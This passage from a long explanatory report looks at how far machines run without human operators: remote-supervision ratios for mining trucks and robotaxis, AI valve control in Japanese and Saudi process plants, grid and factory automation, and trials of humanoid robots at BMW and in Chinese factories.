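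| Paris Metro Line 1 (2011) | New trains on a line opened in 1900 | Closed track with platform doors | Staff in a central control room |
| Maasvlakte II container terminal, Rotterdam (2015) | New cranes and vehicles | Fenced terminal | Remote operators for the quay cranes |
| John Deere tractor (2022) | New tractors, later also retrofits of recent ones | A mapped field | A farmer with a phone |
| *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian cargo ship (2022) | Built for autonomy | A short coastal route | A crew on board when service began |
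| Reliable Robotics' Cessna cargo plane (2023) | Converted | A 12-minute test flight | One remote pilot |

In Paris, the transit operator changed the stations as much as the trains. It put doors along the platforms of a century-old line to keep passengers from falling or climbing onto the track, the hardest thing a driver had to watch for. The Rotterdam terminal divides the work by difficulty. Software runs the cranes that stack containers in the yard, where every position is known, while people in a control room operate the cranes that reach over ships.

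The container ship *Yara Birkeland* was designed to sail without a crew but entered service with one. The Cessna flew with nobody on board, but using one remote pilot per aircraft does not reduce the number of pilots needed.

### How many machines can one person serve?

Suppose a machine needs six minutes of help every two hours. That takes up 5 per cent of a person's time, so one person can serve at most 20 such machines. To reach that limit, the calls for help would have to arrive with no gaps or overlaps. If they arrive at random and each gets an immediate response, two or more of the 20 machines will need help at the same moment about 26 per cent of the time. With ten machines per person, that falls to about 9 per cent. An employer therefore has to accept either some machines standing idle or some helpers with nothing to do.

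A larger team copes better. If ten helpers share 100 machines, the ratio is still one to ten, but calls outnumber helpers only about 1 per cent of the time. This holds only when the calls are unrelated. A dust storm, a lost radio link or an unexpected road closure can stop many machines at once, leaving too few helpers to answer the calls.

CiDi claims the highest ratio in the mining reports, about one supervisor for every 100 trucks at some sites. By the same arithmetic, each truck there could need at most 72 seconds of help every two hours. Pitts warns against treating this ratio as a general standard, because it depends on the mine's layout, the traffic, how similar the trucks are and how reliable communications are.

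Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles in its fleet. Human Progress takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably right, but the ratio overstates how little help they need, because many of the 3,000 cars will have been parked or charging. Seventy staff on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about one hour for every 340 miles driven. Waymo gives no speed, but if the cars average 20 miles an hour, there is one assistant for about every 17 moving cars. The cars' actual need for help is lower than that, because some of the assistants will be waiting for a call.

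The type of help also matters, because a person can briefly advise many cars in an hour but can steer only one at a time. Waymo's remote staff advise the car and don't drive it, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In rare cases some of them can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, but as of February they had done so only in training.

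Regulators can also set the ratio. Human Progress reports that China long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and has since relaxed the rule. In the United States, Senator Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies how often people intervene and how long the signal takes to reach the vehicle, and concluded that the public understands little about these helpers' role. Oitzman mentions a "person in the loop" for Bedrock but gives no ratio, so the labour saved by its empty cabs is unknown.

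### Which settings suit unattended machines?

Whether engineers converted a machine or built it for autonomy is a poor predictor of success. The Bagdad mine's converted trucks and Rio Tinto's converted locomotives do full production work, while the ship *Yara Birkeland*, built for autonomy, began operating with a crew. Conversion affects a project's cost and difficulty, especially on old machines without electronic controls, but the setting seems to matter more.

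Control over who and what comes near a machine is the clearest advantage in running it without an operator. Mines, private railways and fenced terminals all have this control, and most of the large fleets work there. Waymo is the main exception, and it needed many years of development and a large support organisation to operate without that control. Repetition also helps, because a machine that makes the same trip thousands of times meets few situations its developers haven't seen. Bedrock started with bulk digging and left trenches for later for this reason.

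Machines are also easier to run without an operator if they can stop safely and with little disruption. When a haul truck stops on a private road, the mine loses a few minutes of production. The truck can therefore halt whenever its software's confidence is low, and one person can deal with many trucks in turn. An aircraft needs someone ready to respond at once, so even very reliable aircraft are hard to supervise in large numbers.

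Driverless machines also need up-to-date information about their surroundings. Staff who close a road in a mine can remove it from the trucks' map at the same time. On a public freeway, the road crew doesn't work for the company running the cars, and each car has to detect the closure with its sensors. Connecting road crews' plans to the cars' maps might prevent more errors at closures than better driving software would, provided that the crews kept the plans up to date.

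This pattern partly reflects where companies chose to start. Large, remote sites are easier for the technology, and their high labour costs and many identical machines give owners more reason to pay for it. Driverless machines might also be technically feasible in a small contractor's yard but absent because nobody has tried to sell them there. Waymo's difficulties on freeways, however, cannot be explained by a lack of money or effort. An excavator repairing a water main in a busy street would face pedestrians, buried cables, weak satellite signals and a different excavation every day, and none of the projects described here comes close to showing that it could work there alone.

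## How far can factories, power plants and networks run with no one at the controls?

A refinery has most of the conditions that let driverless trucks work in mines. It is fixed in place, its materials move through pipes, and a fence keeps the public out. Automatic controllers have done much of the routine work in such plants for decades, and since 2022 AI has taken over some of the valves that experienced staff had still been setting by hand. On a normal day, a well-equipped plant may need very little from the people monitoring it. Companies still employ them to handle start-ups, breakdowns and unforeseen conditions.

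### How a plant already controls itself

Most plant control relies on feedback loops. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target (the set point), and a valve, motor or heater changes to close the gap. Suppose a tank should hold two metres of water and the sensor reads 1.8. The usual controller, called PID for proportional-integral-derivative, sets the inlet valve like this:

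valve opening = P × error + I × (error added up over time) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

The P term responds to the missing 20 centimetres. The I term grows while the level stays low, as it would with a leak, and keeps opening the valve. The D term eases the valve back when the level is rising fast, which limits overshoot. An engineer tunes the numbers P, I and D for each loop.

A large refinery has thousands of control loops. Programmable logic controllers, which are small rugged computers, run many of them, along with fixed sequences such as starting a pump and then opening its outlet. Supervisory software collects the readings, displays them in the control room and passes on the staff's commands. Some plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts set points accordingly. According to Yokogawa (2022),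 a Japanese maker of control systems, PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and advanced control works poorly when raw materials or machinery change significantly.

Safety equipment is separate from the main controller. Interlocks block dangerous actions, for example by keeping a burner off until a fan has cleared out any gas. A safety shutdown system usually has its own sensors, logic and valves, so it can cut off the fuel even if the main controller has failed.

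People do the rest. Control-room staff watch trends, answer alarms and change targets, while field staff walk the site, turn hand valves, take samples and listen for failing pumps. Start-up is especially busy because the plant is still far from the conditions its control loops are tuned for, so staff have to run many of them manually.

### AI at the valves

People still operated some valves because neither PID nor advanced control could manage them. One set was on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant then owned by JSR. The column boiled a liquid mixture to separate two substances with similar boiling points. Staff adjusted the valves around the clock to keep the liquid at the right level, meet the quality standard and use as much waste heat as possible. Sudden rain or snow could upset the balance.

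Yokogawa and JSR put a reinforcement-learning system, software that learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, in control of those valves. The team trained it in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked the system against past operating records and live readings, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. After these checks, they connected it to the plant's existing control system, with the interlocks and emergency shutdown still in place. The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and made product good enough to ship. Staff had to do little more than monitor it.

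Yokogawa (2023) reported that the test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and went on for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The same AI model kept working after engineers modified the plant. Steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control, and the new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system.

Larger systems followed. In 2021, the oil company ENEOS and the software firm Preferred Networks tested an AI system for two days on a unit that extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The AI later began running the unit continuously, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023). Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the companies then moved on to a crude oil unit, where the AI also has to handle switches from one crude oil to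 another. In Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control the core of a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant, according to Yokogawa (2025).

| Unit | Start of AI control | What the AI handles | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSR (now ENEOS Materials) distillation column | January 2022 | Valves that staff had set by hand | 40% less steam than manual control |
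| ENEOS butadiene unit, Kawasaki | January 2023 | 363 sensors, 9 valves | More economical and efficient than manual operation |
| ENEOS crude oil unit, Kawasaki | January 2024 | 930 sensors, 13 valves | More stable and efficient than manual operation |
| Aramco acid gas unit, Fadhili | Announced October 2025 | The core process of the unit | 10–15% less steam and amine (the absorbing chemical), about 5% less power |

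These are strong results for steady running, but they come from the companies that sell or use the systems. The three Japanese results are comparisons with manual control, and none of the announcements gives figures for how often a person had to step in. At Fadhili, Yokogawa reports a significant decrease in manual intervention, so people still step in sometimes. The announcements also don't describe an AI starting a unit from cold or restarting it after an emergency stop. Each system runs one unit, or part of one, on a much larger site.

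Honeywell is trying to automate the response to abnormal situations as well. In June, after a live trial at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, Honeywell (2026) introduced software whose AI agents are meant to detect and correct problems before an alarm sounds. In several pilots, the software predicted problems an average of five to ten minutes before the alarm. GCC Business News' *Borouge advances AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* reports that the trial demonstrated the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent and cut downtime by 20 per cent, but does not report these gains as achieved.

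Other companies leave the decision to a person. At Evonik's sites in Marl and Antwerp, AI takes seconds to recommend an efficient way to run the plant, and the operator decides whether to follow it. In the first applications, steam use per unit of output fell by about 6 per cent.

### Control rooms where AI mostly advises

Many parts of the electricity grid already respond to faults without immediate human intervention, according to the US energy laboratory NLR. When lightning strikes a power line, for example, protective relays detect the surge and disconnect the line in a fraction of a second. Control-room staff work over minutes and hours, rerouting power around overloaded lines and approving maintenance.

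One of the most substantial uses of AI in grid operations so far is checking requests to take generators or lines out of service. California's grid operator receives more than 700 of these requests a day, covering much of the western United States, and reviewing a day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system, reports that AI agents now analyse more than 500 next-day requests every night in under eight minutes. Human reviewers still make the decisions, so the time saved is probably much less than 40 hours.

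AI that advises on the live network is less advanced. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions, used by the Dutch transmission company TenneT, as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It gives staff evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis project at TenneT, found that such tools still only provide one-way assistance, from software to person. EPRI (2026), an American power research institute, has a demonstration assistant that explains grid alarms and recently began suggesting basic actions.

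Utilities have reason to be cautious about AI. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved both fast and slow work. Voltage rose, generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and the grid collapsed in about half a minute, too fast for control-room staff to stop it. The staff then worked until about four the next morning to restore Spain's transmission network, a task the automatic protection was not designed to do.

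Nuclear plants are run even more cautiously. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, and normally at least four licensed staff on each shift at a single-reactor plant. Stopping a reactor is also less of a safeguard than stopping an excavator, because the reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay cool for 72 hours after an accident without any action by staff, but it generates no electricity during that time. So far, nuclear plants have used AI mainly for supporting work, such as searching plant documents at Diablo Canyon in California.

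Many hydroelectric stations, pumping stations and small waterworks have had no resident staff for decades. Automatic controllers run them, and alarms call out a worker when something goes wrong. Workers also visit to refill chemicals, take samples and clear debris from the intake screens. A full reservoir or storage tank often gives them hours to arrive before customers notice a fault.

Data-centre cooling also tolerates mistakes, in this case because the old controls can take over at once. In 2018 Google's AI company DeepMind went from recommending cooling settings to controlling them directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the local control system checked against limits set by staff. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*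 (Luo et al., 2022) reported smaller savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two other sites.

### What happens when a factory turns off the lights

A "lights-out" factory can work in the dark because nobody on the production line needs to see, but the term often describes only one shift or one part of a building. In a machine shop, for example, a machinist might spend the afternoon clamping raw metal onto 24 pallets, which a conveyor then feeds one by one to a milling machine. If each part takes 40 minutes, the machine can run for 16 hours, from five in the afternoon until nine the next morning. Someone then unloads the parts, clears away the shavings, replaces worn cutters and loads the next batch.

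Longer unattended runs require a much lower rate of jams. If one part in 100 jams the machine, it will get through a night's 24 parts about 79 per cent of the time. A 30-day run would make 1,080 parts, and at that rate the machine would almost never finish. For a 50 per cent chance of finishing, the shop would have to cut jams to about one part in 1,560.

*Fade to Black* (Null and Caulfield, 2003) reported that robots at the Japanese company FANUC were building about 50 other robots a day and could work unsupervised for as long as 30 days. Long runs are easier for FANUC because it makes standard products and designed the line for robots. They still depend on stocks of parts and on people to service the line between runs.

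Other well-known examples have more people than the label suggests. In 2012, John Markoff of the *New York Times* found several dozen workers on each shift alongside 128 robot arms at a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands, about a tenth as many workers as at a sister plant in China. Xiaomi says it has automated all the "key" processes at the phone factory it opened in Beijing in 2024, which leaves open how many people do the others.

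### One failure every hundred days

An upset is a disturbance that pushes a plant away from its normal state, such as a blocked filter or a change in the raw material. If a plant has ten upsets a day and its software handles 99.9 per cent of them, the software fails once every 100 days on average. The plant's owner might be happy with that, but across 1,000 such plants the software would fail ten times a day.

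Most failures would probably end in a spoiled batch or a safe shutdown, but safety systems can fail too. Safety integrity level 2, a common industrial grade, allows a safety system to fail up to once in every 100 times it has to act. If all ten daily failures relied on systems that only just met this grade, one would get past them every ten days on average.

It also takes a long time to show that software is this reliable. Even with no failures, a test needs about 3,000 upsets to establish a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which would take 300 days at ten upsets a day. Yokogawa doesn't report the number of upsets in JSR's 35-day test. At ten a day there would have been 350, and even if the software handled all of them, its failure rate could still be nearly 0.9 per cent, more than eight times the rate assumed here. The calculation also assumes that future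 upsets will be similar to past ones.

Ten failures a day across 1,000 plants wouldn't necessarily require a crew at every plant. If the failures were unrelated and a remote specialist could resolve each one in four hours, five specialists on duty would be enough more than 99 per cent of the time. They would also get plenty of practice. But they would know each plant less well than its own staff do, and they could not turn a hand valve or look inside a pump.

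### The hardest moments and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers leave operators the tasks that they could not work out how to automate, which are often rare and difficult. Skills also fade without use, so operators are out of practice when they need those skills most. They also have to monitor a system that almost never goes wrong, and Bainbridge cited evidence that people can't watch such a system closely for more than about half an hour.

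Crews in the imaginary plant would lose almost all their practice in handling upsets. If five crews share the shifts equally, each handles 730 upsets a year without the software. With it, each handles about one every 16 months, and only when the software has already failed.

They would also have little time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that control-room staff came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The warning in Honeywell's pilots was only five to ten minutes, although good software might help by explaining what had happened and what it had already tried. Honeywell also expects its product to let less experienced operators run a plant with the knowledge of a veteran. This may well work, but the plant will still need an experienced operator for problems the software can't solve.

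There is some evidence from medicine that people's skills fade when they work with automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 per cent before. Other changes could explain part of the fall, and reading a colonoscopy image is unlike running a refinery. But these doctors were still doing the procedure regularly, whereas a plant operator might go a year without a real emergency and so could lose more skill.

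The panel of grid specialists that Khuhro describes saw people as a second line of defence against critical events that the AI misses. If Bainbridge is right, this defence weakens as the AI improves, unless employers pay for more training. Simulators help, but she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

Software has a similar problem with unknown faults. Evonik explains that a plant's records cover only a fraction of its possible states, because some are rare and others have never occurred. Its engineers therefore simulated more than a million operating scenarios to train their AI. This should work well for unusual mixtures and temperatures, where the physics is known. It won't prepare the AI for a valve that someone has installed backwards, unless an engineer thought to simulate that mistake. A more general AI might work out the fault from the physics and the plant's documents,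 as a good engineer would, but the results from JSR and Kawasaki are not evidence that AI can do this.

Operators can also make an emergency worse. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, emergency cooling started automatically, but staff misread the situation and reduced the cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident is a good reason to automate the response to every emergency that engineers can foresee, though Bainbridge's argument still applies to unforeseen ones.

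Clearer information would help both people and software. A refinery in Romania cut its control-system alarms by more than 95 per cent, according to Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026). Most of the earlier alarms were presumably a nuisance that made the important ones harder to find.

### What older plants lack

The JSR column was a good candidate for AI because it already had a digital control system and valves that software could move. Many older plants have dial gauges that someone reads on a walk around the site, valves with handwheels, and control panels with no data link. Adding a wireless sensor is often easy. Putting a motor on a valve is harder, because the motor needs power and cabling, and sometimes the plant has to stop while workers fit it. Until the manual valves have motors, software can run the control loops, but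 a person has to set those valves to route the flow for a start-up.

Existing sensors can also give false readings. In March 2005, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. The level gauge covered only the bottom few metres. It showed less than three metres and falling when the liquid had reached about 48 metres, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The resulting explosion killed 15 people. An AI that relied on the gauge would have made the same mistake, but one that compared the flow into the tower with the flow out could have detected the error.

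Inaccurate drawings are harder to detect. Over several decades, workers add bypasses, remove pumps and reroute pipes, and they don't always update the drawings. JSR's team built its simulator from design information. At a plant with outdated drawings, an AI trained this way would learn to control equipment that no longer exists. Comparing the simulator with operating records would expose some errors, but only for conditions in which the plant has already run. A laser scan can show where the pipes run now, but someone has to go and try a forty-year-old valve to find out whether it still closes fully.

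## Can general-purpose robots work at stations built for people?

A robot with arms and hands could, in principle, walk up to an old valve and try to turn it. Most factory workstations are also designed for a worker with hands, who picks up a part, puts it in a machine and takes it out again. General-purpose robots started doing some of this work on production lines in 2025 and 2026. They handle one repetitive task at a time, often more slowly than a person, and most are still in trials.

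### How a robot learns to handle things

Engineers traditionally program a robot arm by specifying each movement. This works if every part arrives in the same position, but it is hopeless for a crumpled towel. Developers of general-purpose robots therefore train neural networks, often starting with demonstrations. A person teleoperates the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movement of each joint. Training then adjusts the network to bring its choices as close as possible to the person's:

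error = average of (movement the network chose − movement the person made)²

A network trained only to imitate has trouble recovering from mistakes. A small error puts the robot's hand somewhere the demonstrator's hand never went, and the next error is likely to be larger. It helps to check the cameras and replan more often. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, reports in *Scaling Helix* that frequent replanning let its robot correct its grip in mid-movement when a parcel shifted.

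Many developers now use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and produce movements. Large models are too slow to control a hand directly, so a common design has a slow planner direct a fast controller. In Figure's *Helix*, the planner interprets the scene and the instruction, and the controller turns that interpretation into movements 200 times a second. The speed matters when something slips, because a falling part drops almost eight centimetres in an eighth of a second but only about a tenth of a millimetre between two of the controller's updates.

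Robots learn to walk and balance largely by practising in simulation. A computer runs many virtual copies of the robot, rewards the ones that stay upright and follow the intended motion, and varies details such as friction so that the skill carries over to a real robot. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained its whole-body controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once and on over 1,000 hours of human motion data. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

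Simulators are much less accurate about cloth, cables and the friction between a finger and an object, which helps explain why humanoids are so much better at running than at housework. In August 2026 a Chinese humanoid called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026). A month later Figure's newest robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

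Handling skills therefore need real-world data, which robots collect slowly. A training centre in Cixi, China, expects just over 90 hours of useful training a day from its 40 robots combined, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Recording people is far quicker. Figure's dataset of human behaviour, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of activity every second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That would come to about 50,000 hours a day. But a robot's body differs from a person's, so it isn't obvious how much of this data it can use. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms entirely from first-person video of people, though navigation doesn't require knowing how hard to grip an object.

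### Three chores in thirty homes

Figure ran a larger test of this transfer in September 2026. Its Figure 03 robots, running a new model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, and Figure collected no data in the test homes. It also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training for those chores.

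The scoring was strict. To pass the tidying test, for example, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys without a person stepping in even once for safety. According to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, in a blind evaluation. With a version of the model that had not learned from Index, the success rate was 9 per cent.

The two versions had the same design and the same task data, so the comparison is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot to cope with unfamiliar rooms. It is weaker evidence of progress since earlier robots, because the 9 per cent version started from random settings, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, was built on an existing vision-language model. Helix 2.5 improved on Helix 02 in how widely its skills transferred. In 30 unfamiliar homes, and with half as much task data, it matched the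 success rate that Helix 02 had achieved at a single site where Figure had collected training data.

A 56 per cent success rate on whole tasks can also come from a much higher rate on individual movements. If a robot clears a room of 14 equally difficult toys 56 per cent of the time, it must handle each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time. To clear 99 per cent of rooms, it could fail on only about one toy in 1,400. Alternatively, it could notice and fix its mistakes, as Helix 2.5 can sometimes do. 凤凰网 describes a video in which the robot missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and picked it up on the second attempt.

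Factory stations are easier for robots than homes in one respect, because the same few parts arrive all day. But the robot must finish each part within a set cycle time to avoid delaying the next machine, a limit that doesn't apply to tidying a bedroom or folding a towel.

### What the robots did at BMW

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, usually in a place its developer chose. A pilot tests whether the robot can keep doing that task in a customer's workplace. In paid production work, the customer relies on the robot's output.

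In a typical demonstration, a robot running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, making 61 separate movements with no human help (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). A single successful run does not show how often the robot fails.

The most informative pilot so far took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It used two Figure 02 robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They moved sheet-metal parts from racks or bins to a fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running, with a tolerance of five millimetres and about two seconds for each placement.

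Figure wanted the robot to load three parts in an 84-second cycle, get more than 99 per cent of cycles right, and need no human intervention during a shift. The company's account gives no results for any of these targets. Its total of 90,000 parts, at three per cycle, works out to 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. That is little more than half the target rate, although the robots may have spent some of the time waiting for the line. Even with 99 per cent accuracy at the target speed, about four of the 430 or so cycles in a ten-hour shift would go wrong, and someone would have to deal with them.

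The pilot ran long enough to show that the forearm failed more often than any other part. The forearm packs three joints' worth of movement, electronics and moving cables into a small space. Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next model.

BMW also had to adapt the workplace, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving its 5G coverage (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). BMW Group chose the body shop because it was already highly automated, with transport robots delivering nearly all the material and staff who were used to new machines. BMW Group says that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to regular shifts faster than it had expected. The robots therefore did use a station meant for people, but in one of the parts of the plant best prepared for them.

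Figure 03 started a less orderly job at Spartanburg in June 2026. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. The parts may have shifted in transit, so the robot has to find each one. It also has to pull the heavy trolley. After four or five hours, a second robot takes over while the first charges, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. BMW was still validating this use and gave no target for the number of robots. A BMW vice president told reporters that the robots are "still slower than humans" (The Star, *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories*, 2026).

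Other carmakers are at a similar stage. Mercedes is testing humanoids from the US company Apptronik for sorting and handling components, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. BMW planned a second pilot at its Leipzig plant from summer 2026, using a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body in battery assembly and component manufacturing. DW reports that two robots are being tested there.

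### One station at a time in Chinese factories

Chinese manufacturers have published more figures on speed and accuracy. The results below come from the robot companies, as reported by People's Daily Online and China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

| Robot | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Aitu's garment robots | Separating pieces of fabric for sewing | 97% success with one fabric and type of product |
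| PIABOT's G2 | A trial at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 tasks in eight hours with no errors |
| PIABOT's G2 | Tapping (threading) holes in aluminium seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a worker |
| Eight Agibot robots | Loading, unloading and moving parts on a tablet line | Operation around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026 |

These robots aren't always slower than people. On the tapping task, the G2 at its best speed would finish about 40 per cent more parts an hour than the worker. The task suits a robot because the parts are rigid and identical.

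Fabric is much harder. At a 97 per cent success rate, one separation in 33 fails, so a garment made of 20 pieces would avoid a failure only about 54 per cent of the time. A worker can quickly fix most of these failures, but then the factory still needs the worker. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, says humanoids do individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people. A robot that has learned to handle one material may also struggle with another.

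The G2 worked for eight hours without an error, which is encouraging, but the run was too short to prove very high reliability. A robot that made one error per 760 tasks on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,283 tasks perfectly. Agibot's trial lasted longer, and one of the company's executives said the robots were doing actual production work, although China Daily calls the run a "prototype validation".

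Setting up Agibot's first workstation took about four months, and each copy took one or two weeks. A factory with 50 identical stations could therefore do the long setup once, but a repair shop with 50 different jobs might have to repeat it for each job, unless a model like Helix 2.5 makes skills easier to transfer.

Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, said his company has worked on deployments in car factories since 2024, but its robots do only simple assembly there, less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task. His account fits Counterpoint Research figures, reported by Gasgoo, that manufacturing, warehousing and logistics accounted for less than 18 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Entertainment, performance, research and data collection accounted for over 60 per cent.

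Paid production work is rarer still. In one clear case, Digit, a two-legged robot from the US company Agility Robotics, has moved plastic boxes at a GXO warehouse in Georgia under a commercial contract since 2024. By late 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 boxes, an average of a few hundred per working day. A person might move that many in an hour or two.

Even a robot that is on sale may need human help. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid that the company says has basic autonomy, and owners will be able to schedule a remote expert for harder chores. Salvador points out that any assessment of such a robot's autonomy or cost has to include the expert's time.

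### Robots at the controls

At BMW's Spartanburg plant, the Figure robot only had to load machines, not operate them. The welding robots already ran automatically, and BMW connected the Figure robot to its production software through standard interfaces. A lot of older equipment starts only when somebody pulls a lever or turns a key. Engineers have been trying for more than 20 years to build robots that can do this, starting before AIST put its humanoid in a backhoe.

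The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency, tested the idea under disaster conditions. In the 2015 final, each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task such as throwing a switch, cross rubble and climb stairs. DRC-HUBO, entered by the South Korean university KAIST, won by completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Only three of the 23 teams finished the course, and several robots fell over. People directed the robots remotely over a deliberately unreliable connection, so the contest tested human judgement combined with limited automation.

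KAIST later developed PIBOT, a humanoid robot meant to fly an ordinary aircraft from the pilot's seat. Its developers said in 2023 that it worked the controls and switches with its arms and used a language model to draw on flight manuals. It had flown in a simulator, and they planned to try it in a real light aircraft. They hoped to move one robot between different aircraft, whereas Reliable Robotics' Cessna retrofit, which needed no robotic fingers, had to suit that particular aircraft.

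Recent examples are more modest. Figure's robot started the dishwasher at the end of its dishwasher run in January 2026, and other humanoids have driven cars in demonstrations. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists driving among the jobs that non-humanoid robots already do better. Running an old lathe is much harder than pressing a button on a dishwasher, because the operator listens to the cut and feels vibration through the handwheel. Having a robot work the controls of such a machine makes most sense if the machine is used too little to justify retrofitting it with motors and a data link, which will usually be the better option for one that runs all day.

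### Can a robot be dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks thinks today's humanoids are learning from the wrong data. In a 2025 essay, he pointed out that companies were training robots mainly on video and teleoperation, which record how hands move but very little of what they feel. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people use to detect contact, sense when something is slipping and adjust their grip. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture the right signals. They have no comparable tradition of recording touch, so he expects that more video will not produce real dexterity.

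Robots are starting to gain some sense of touch. Figure fed force measurements into its parcel-handling system, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that Figure 03's fingertips can detect three grams of force. Cameras in its palms let it see objects that its hands would otherwise hide. In demonstrations, the robot has removed a single pill from a box and dispensed five millilitres from a syringe. These sensors partly resolve Brooks's complaint about the hardware, but the training problem remains. A video of someone tightening a bottle cap shows the fingers turning but not how hard they squeeze, so the robot has to learn the force from its own experience, which is much scarcer than video.

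Binder accepts that robot hands are much less capable than human ones, but thinks this matters little for industry. People can do most tasks in mittens, though slowly. Some people who have lost an arm use a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, to farm, weld and do construction work. People with numb fingertips can still lift a full glass, and people born without arms have learned to fly aircraft with their feet. Teleoperators have used simple grippers for many different household and tabletop tasks, which Binder also takes as proof that the hardware is good enough.

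Binder's best evidence is teleoperation. Operators often get little or no touch feedback, so their success shows that sight and a good understanding of objects can make up for much of the missing touch. It also shows what the actual robot can do. But a recording of a successful attempt doesn't show how fast or reliable the work would be over a full shift. Binder notes that the collections of recordings contain few examples of tool use or forceful work. He expects specialised machines to do those jobs in a factory, which is reasonable for a new production line but less so for an old workshop.

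The human examples show how well a human brain can adapt to a different body, usually after long practice, but they don't show that a robot could manage with no feedback at all. People who wear a body-powered hook work it by moving their shoulders, and they can feel through the cable and harness how hard it is pulling. Many of them also have one natural hand. A pilot who flies with their feet still has a sense of touch, because feet have plenty of touch receptors.

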